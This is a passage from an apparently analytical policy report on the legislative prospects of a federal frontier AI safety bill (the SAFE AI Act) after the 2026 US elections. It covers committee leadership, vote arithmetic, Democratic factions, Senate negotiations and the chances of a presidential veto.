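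In the Senate, the bill would probably go to the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, will lose the post when the Democrats take over. The majority party normally promotes its senior member on each committee to chair. Going by the outgoing Congress, that would be Maria Cantwell of Washington at Senate Commerce and Frank Pallone of New Jersey at House Energy and Commerce. Cantwell sponsored a 2024 bill to give CAISI's predecessor a statutory basis, so one part of the SAFE AI Act should be familiar to her.

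A special committee on AI could upset this arrangement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a public position on a joint committee.

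A special committee would give the SAFE AI Act a hearing before members who had chosen to work on the subject. But the committee would take months to set up, and House select committees often cannot send a bill to the floor. If Jeffries wants a law in 2027, the existing committees would probably be faster.

### What the new majorities can do

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. The table shows which votes they could win on their own if every member takes part and no Democrat defects.

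| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

In the House, Democrats could lose 41 of their members and still pass the bill without any Republican votes. The Senate is harder because opponents can keep a debate going until 60 senators vote to end it. The Democratic majority could abolish the 60-vote rule, but this would achieve little if the president vetoed the bill.

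The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is one possible source of Republican votes. Its seven founding Republicans are fewer than a quarter of the 31 Republicans the House would need to override a veto. A caucus has no formal power over bills, but this one plans to propose, review and endorse them. Co-chair George Whitesides wants it to be a "conduit" that refines legislation and brings it to the House floor, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). Whitesides thinks other House groups focus on educating members or writing bills within one party.

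Beyer also co-chairs the caucus, so it could review the SAFE AI Act early in the new Congress. An endorsement that included most of its Republicans would help the bill more than a long list of Democratic cosponsors. Nathaniel Moran, the caucus's Republican co-chair, has argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. The safeguards he has in mind may not go as far as government testing before internal use.

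Voters gave both parties some reason to act. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, a majority described AI and data centers as a major influence on their vote. But the question combined AI with data centers, which raise concerns about electricity bills and land that the SAFE AI Act does not address. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 jurisdictions voted against unchecked data center development in local ballot measures. A member of Congress could respond to those voters without supporting a frontier safety law.

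The 18-month delay also weakens the electoral case for the bill. Irwin and colleagues argue that voters will judge the Democrats in 2028 by whether AI policy has improved their daily lives. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, most duties would start on 1 September 2028, about nine weeks before the presidential election. If it became law after 7 May 2027, those duties would start after election day. Members could still campaign on passing the bill, but they would have few results to show.

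The new majority will find it easier to hold hearings than to pass laws, because a committee can call witnesses without the Senate's agreement or the president's signature. Many of the hearings members have promised concern Nvidia's chip sales and the White House's ties to industry, and these may take committee time away from safety bills. But hearings on the OpenAI break-ins could help the SAFE AI Act by putting evidence about weak test environments and late disclosure on the public record.

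### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats agree that Congress should regulate AI but disagree about how. Progressives, led on this issue by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, favor moratoriums, protection for workers and taxes on AI companies. Business-friendly members prefer milder versions of these policies, such as pacing advanced AI instead of banning it. Irwin and colleagues also describe a group that would start with widely accepted measures, such as the disclosure rules in state law, and another that has adopted the safety lobby's demands for independent audits and chip controls. One party insider told them there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark".

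The SAFE AI Act has something for most of these groups. In August, Jacobs worked with Greg Casar, a Texas progressive, on a bill to protect workers from AI, which should help her with the left of the party. The clause on growth in capabilities could appeal to members who want to pace AI, and the evaluators should please those who follow the safety groups. Members who want to start small are likely to find the bill too ambitious, but they could support its safety frameworks and incident reports and ask to postpone the rest.

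Some progressives may find the SAFE AI Act too weak. In September Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, Gold reported, and Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. None of these measures appears in the descriptions of the Act by its sponsors or by Hashim and colleagues. Progressives who expect public concern to grow might prefer to wait for a stronger bill, but dangerous models could arrive before Congress is willing to pass one. The SAFE AI Act also would not prevent a later Congress from going further.

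House Democratic leaders may also have their own plan. In June the three co-chairs of the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (*House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Ted Lieu, one of the three, said the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year (860 AM The Answer, *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*).

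Lieu complained that the June draft left out many issues. The SAFE AI Act leaves out even more because it concentrates on frontier safety, but that would matter less if the commission used it as the safety chapter of a larger package. Lieu has worked with two of the sponsors before, when he, Beyer and Jacobs introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*.

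Adding rules on jobs, children and data centers to the bill would attract more Democrats, but each addition would also give Republican senators another reason to vote no. A narrow bill on catastrophic risks has a better chance of winning four Republican votes in the Senate.

### The Senate talks

Senators came closest to a bipartisan deal in September 2026, when Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a safety bill together. Gold's sources called it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it within a week.

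Stan reported that companies would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could have gone to federal court if the government blocked a model. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Another proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

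That proposal would have burdened the government less than the SAFE AI Act does, because officials could ask for evidence instead of producing it. But it would have worked badly for misalignment, where METR found that even Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Officials would have needed technical staff to see the weaknesses in a similar report.

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar also had competition from Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal. In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the pair were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, not including the one from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar.

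Because of the elections, Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate floor and the Commerce Committee in January, so they will no longer decide which bills get a vote. But the Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate, and Thune and Cruz have already shown that they might accept letting the government block models. Klobuchar ran for governor of Minnesota this year, so the Democrats may need someone else to lead any new talks.

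Thune and Cruz's draft would have overridden state AI laws, and they may well ask for that again. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would find that hard to accept, since Maloy, like the two Democrats, presented leaving room for the states as one of the bill's merits. Both sides might accept a temporary pause on new state rules, like the one in the 2016 chemicals law.

The state election results will add to the pressure for a deal. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas from Republicans. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. If several states pass frontier AI laws in 2027, developers will have a stronger reason to accept strict federal rules in return for a single standard, but the states will have more to lose from that standard.

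### President Trump's signature

Even a bill with 60 votes in the Senate needs the president's consent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law. The president can let a bill become law without signing it by not acting on it for ten days, excluding Sundays, while Congress is in session. Trump might prefer this if the bill were popular but he did not want to take responsibility for it.

In June the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Since then, the administration has forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and its SI Force has told developers to hire outside auditors. The administration no longer seems to object to government intervention as such. But the powers it has used so far leave it a great deal of discretion, and the SAFE AI Act would attach standards and due process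 to some of them. The bill would also protect state laws like the ones Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge.

If the president signed the bill, his Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, on firmer legal ground than export controls. Most other measures would begin 18 months later, so Trump could sign the bill after 20 July 2027 and leave them to the next president. The delay might reassure Democrats who want a strong regulator but don't trust this administration with one, though they would still have to accept giving the administration the emergency power first.

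An override looks unlikely. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, and that was on the annual defense bill, which members of both parties consider essential. Attaching AI safety rules to a defense bill would make them harder to veto. Lawmakers are already trying to add stricter chip export controls to this year's bill, but the SAFE AI Act draft came out too late to have much chance of being included. If Congress added it to the following year's bill and passed that bill in December 2027, most of the act's duties would begin in June 2029.
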